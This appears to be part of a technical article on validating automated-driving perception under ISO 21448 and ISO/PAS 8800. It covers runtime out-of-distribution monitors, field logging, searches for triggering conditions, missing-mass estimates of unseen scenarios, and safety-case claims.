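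They could avoid the problem by measuring *R* as a whole. A *validation target* is a value that shows whether a system meets its acceptance criterion, and ISO's example is an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Such a run includes whatever unknown scenarios the car meets, and it tests the network, the monitor and the response together. But showing with 95% confidence that hazardous behaviour occurs less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours of driving without any such behaviour.

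A monitor could shorten this testing considerably. If it were known to miss only 10% of dangerous errors, and every flag led to a safe response, developers would need to show only that the network makes fewer than ten such errors in a million hours, which would take about 300,000 hours. But this tenfold reduction depends entirely on the 10% figure. If the monitor catches 90% of the stand-ins but only half of the real unknowns, the true rate of harm could be five times the limit, and the test results would not show it.

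The monitor must therefore score the stand-ins much as it would score the real unknowns, and there is little reason to expect this in general. Henriksson and colleagues tested the same monitors on noise, house numbers and everyday objects and found very different results. Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector's performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples its developers choose for the test.

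Image generators can produce far more varied stand-ins. Hodge and colleagues describe Dream-Box, which inserts invented objects into images for training a detector and lets engineers inspect the objects on which the detector fails. A generator might combine a person and a bear without anyone requesting that combination. Generated images differ from real ones, though, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) recommends that estimates of residual risk include the extra uncertainty from synthetic data.

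Recently discovered triggering conditions may be the best stand-ins for those still unknown. Developers could take the monitor as it was a year ago and test it on every triggering condition they have discovered since, because these were unknown when they set the threshold. The sample would still be biased, because engineers discover the conditions that cause visible trouble, and a monitor that helped them discover some would score well on those.

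### Shared blind spots

*m* also has to apply to the network's errors, not to unfamiliar inputs in general. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of unusual pedestrians. Multiplying the two gives one undetected miss in 10,000. But if the pedestrians the network misses are mostly those whose features look like an animal's, and the monitor uses the same features, it may miss 80% of them, which would make the true figure eight in 10,000.

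This objection is strongest against what Hodge and colleagues call a *filter*, a detector that is part of the perception network and uses its features. Filters need little extra computation, but their performance depends closely on the network's. A *wrapper* is a separate algorithm around the network, so its output is more independent. But if developers train it on the same images, its training data has the same gaps and wrong labels. Hodge and colleagues cite tests of 20 detection methods in which errors in the training labels clearly worsened detection, and many methods could not distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

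The usual reply is to use a different sensor. ISO 21448 distinguishes a *single-point* functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a *multiple-point* one, which does so only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. If a radar can trigger braking on its own, the camera's failure to recognise the costume becomes part of a multiple-point insufficiency instead of a single-point one. The radar helps less if the car uses it only after the camera has found a pedestrian.

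A second sensor gives the most independence when its check does not rely on learned classes. A lidar network trained on the same drives may have learned that pedestrians are narrow, and so reject a person in a bulky costume. A rule that stops the car for any solid object in the lane does not depend on what pedestrians look like. It would also stop the car for a large cardboard box, which is acceptable at low speed but possibly not on a motorway. Neither sensor solves the case of the bus, because the bus is itself a solid object.

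### Flags in the car and flags in a log

So far, the flag has only prevented harm in the moment. The scenario still isn't on the engineers' list, and the next software version may bring the hazard back. The scenario becomes known only if the car stores the flagged images and somebody examines them.

ISO 21448's clause on the operation phase covers the topics to observe in the field and a process for evaluating and resolving the issues found there. Crash reports and customer complaints can reveal these issues without a runtime monitor, but a monitor adds cases in which nothing went wrong.

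The monitor can use a lower threshold for logging images than for braking, because a rate of false alarms that would be intolerable for braking may be acceptable in the log. A thousand cars that each drive for an hour record 36 million images in total. If the monitor flags 0.01% of them, a person who spends one second on each flagged image can review them all in an hour.

A weak monitor can also be good enough for discovery. Suppose the fleet meets people in animal costumes 20 times a year and the monitor has a 20% chance of flagging each encounter. It gives no protection in four out of five encounters, but its chance of flagging at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. This assumes that the encounters are independent. If the monitor fails on all brown costumes for the same reason, more encounters with them don't help, and a large fleet gives false confidence that the problem will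 be discovered.

For the bus, the useful sign in the log is a driver overriding the brakes, or hard braking where the radar shows no pedestrian, rather than an OOD score. Developers who want to find unlisted hazards in familiar images should log such disagreements as well as OOD scores.

### Adee's search for triggering conditions

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a way to use unusual recordings to find new triggering conditions. They used data from four lidars on a car's roof, recorded mostly on European highways, and looked for why the perception software missed objects.

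The analysis started with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Two experts drew the diagram, in which an object is more likely to be missed if it is hidden, if it is cut off at the edge of the view, or if there are reflections, which depend on the road surface and the light. The probabilities came from 80% of the data.

They then searched the remaining 20% for scenes that did not fit:

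1. For each object, look up how probable the outcome was according to the tables. A miss of a fully visible car without reflections, for example, should be rare.
2. Calculate what share of the training objects had an outcome at least as improbable. This is the p-value.
3. Select a scene if more than 5% of its objects have a p-value below 0.05.

On average, this selected 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. In the run that selected the most scenes for missed objects, the experts saw a possible new cause in 33 of the 62 scenes and found no explanation for the other 29. The causes they suggested included dense traffic and vehicle dimensions (20 scenes each), whether a vehicle was parked or moving (11), wrong labels (8) and cars loaded on a trailer (5).

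Finally, they added a suggested cause to the diagram and repeated the search. If the cause is real, fewer scenes should look strange.

| Suggested cause | Effect it should explain | Change in selected scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Hidden objects | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
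| Highway or city | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Parked or moving | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |

The comparison of highway and city was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from cities.

The method narrows the search, but the example is weak evidence that it finds scenarios from area 3. Engineers already knew about dense traffic, even though it was missing from the diagram. Cars on a trailer are closer to a real surprise, but Adee and colleagues could not test them because the data had no label for them. The method also needs correct labels to establish that the software missed something, and raw recordings from a fleet don't have them. Engineers could use a monitor's flags to choose which recordings to label first.

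Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram may remain incomplete after many rounds. An accepted cause may also be a proxy for one that nobody has thought of.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Engineers who keep finding new scenarios will want to know how many are left. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* quotes the standard's aim of making the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario "sufficiently small".

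A classical estimate comes from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, defines the *missing mass* as the total probability of everything that has not appeared in a sample. The estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

We can estimate how often the next scenario will be of a new type by removing each recorded scenario in turn and checking whether its type still occurs among the rest. The type is missing only if that scenario was its sole example, so the estimate is the share of recorded scenarios whose type occurred once. If 20,000 recorded scenarios include 60 such types, about 0.3% of future scenarios will be of an unseen type. If a scenario begins every ten seconds, an unseen type will occur about once an hour.

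Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend this to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Their estimate describes the whole range of use before release, whereas OOD detection scores one input at a time during use. In motion data from wearable sensors and in 275 hospital admissions, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. Neither dataset concerns driving, and the figure depends on how finely the data are divided into types. Pal and colleagues also calculated it from observed frequencies, which give a type that never occurred a probability of zero, so it doesn't measure how much is missing from the data.

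In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat the question as a *coupon collector's problem*, like collecting football stickers until the album is full. They add an imaginary undiscovered type to the known scenario types and simulate how many scenarios developers must record for a 95% chance of seeing every type at least once. The result was about 3,000 scenarios if the imaginary type makes up one in 1,000, and 30,000 if it makes up one in 10,000. For an invented distribution of city traffic with many rare types, the numbers were 46,000 and 48,000. If developers have recorded more than this and no new type has appeared, Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete at the chosen confidence level.

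A check on 30,000 scenarios of ten seconds each needs only 83 hours of recording. The check would usually miss a type that makes up one scenario in 100,000, but a thousand cars each driving an hour a day would encounter that type three or four times daily.

All these estimates depend on what counts as a type. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", already cover everything. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) estimates that a set of 13,599 recorded trajectories is 81.5% complete, but describes each only by the road user's speed when entering and leaving the scene.

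*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to form the categories and then applies Hauer's check. More categories describe traffic better but require more data. The network assigns every scenario, even a truly new one, to the nearest existing category. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of vehicles, which would capture a car reversing on a motorway but not a bear costume or a picture on a bus.

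Developers could estimate, without using categories, how often a new image will lie further than a given distance from every recorded one. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) shows that this frequency is difficult to estimate in general, although it can be estimated for some distributions.

Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would give only the combined probability of areas 3 and 4. An estimate of 0.3% unseen scenarios could mean almost no additional risk or an unacceptable amount. Abrecht and colleagues note that not every rare case is difficult for a network, yet ISO 21448 requires developers to determine which rare cases contribute to the residual risk.

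### Estimates for each driving situation

For scenarios that developers know, field data can show where evidence is limited. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate performance estimate for each. The data can come from *shadow mode*, in which a component runs in the car without influencing its behaviour.

For a situation with *d* detected and *s* missed objects, the paper estimates the detection rate as (*d* + 1) / (*d* + *s* + 2), with an uncertainty of 2 / (*d* + *s* + 2). With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. The paper applies this to people in street images from BDD100K, using a YOLO detector.

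| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in fog. CUBICS weights each estimate by how often the situation occurs to get one figure for a particular use. For a car that meets 90% of its pedestrians in clear daylight and 10% in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.650 + 0.1 × 0.250, or 0.61. With the weights of the original dataset, the combined estimate equals the pooled one, but its uncertainty is 21 times as large because it includes the uncertainty about the rare situations.

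Developers could estimate a monitor's miss rate in the same way, situation by situation. They would soon run short of data, since ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations. The car also has to recognise the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues counted some clear-weather results as fog, even a small share made the estimate for fog look noticeably better.

They state that the combined figure does not account for scenarios nobody has encountered or imagined. A person in a bear costume on a clear day would count towards the "clear, daytime" category, where thousands of ordinary pedestrians would outweigh that one case.

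### Claims for the safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 for systems that contain AI. It also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs its own safety requirements and evidence.

Under the specification, developers derive requirements for managing uncertainty, refine the definition of the input space, limit wrong outputs, and design metrics and thresholds. For the period after release, it covers technical safety measures, field data collection and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. If field data reveal a new risk, countermeasures can include retraining, followed by renewed validation and approval. ISO considers the applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving,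 for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk, so developers have to make a separate safety argument for each project.

Hodge and colleagues warn that researchers often treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "unsafe", and a detector's accuracy as if it were the system's safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still allow serious hazards in the remaining 1%. They add that most studies stop at the component and do not trace an error's effect on the vehicle. They also warn that an object can differ completely in meaning from anything in the training data but share its texture or shape, which makes the object hard for a feature-based detector to flag. They consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses at runtime.

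They recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a demand for "a robust OOD detector". Some claims about a monitor can meet this standard:

- The monitor catches a stated share of the network's dangerous errors in rain, with no more than a stated number of false stops per 1,000 kilometres. Labelled recordings of rain can confirm or refute this for one version of the software.
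- The car notices a blocked lens or an exit from its ODD and reaches a minimal risk condition in time. Engineers can test this on a track.
- Staff review flagged recordings within a set period and add new hazards to the list. An auditor can check this from the records.

Developers can't directly test the claim that a monitor catches 90% of unknown hazardous scenarios, because they have to test it on stand-ins for those scenarios. They can report that it caught 90% of the stand-ins, list the stand-ins, and explain why they expect the real unknowns to be similar. An assessor can then accept the monitor as an additional precaution without using the 90% figure to reduce the required hours of test driving.
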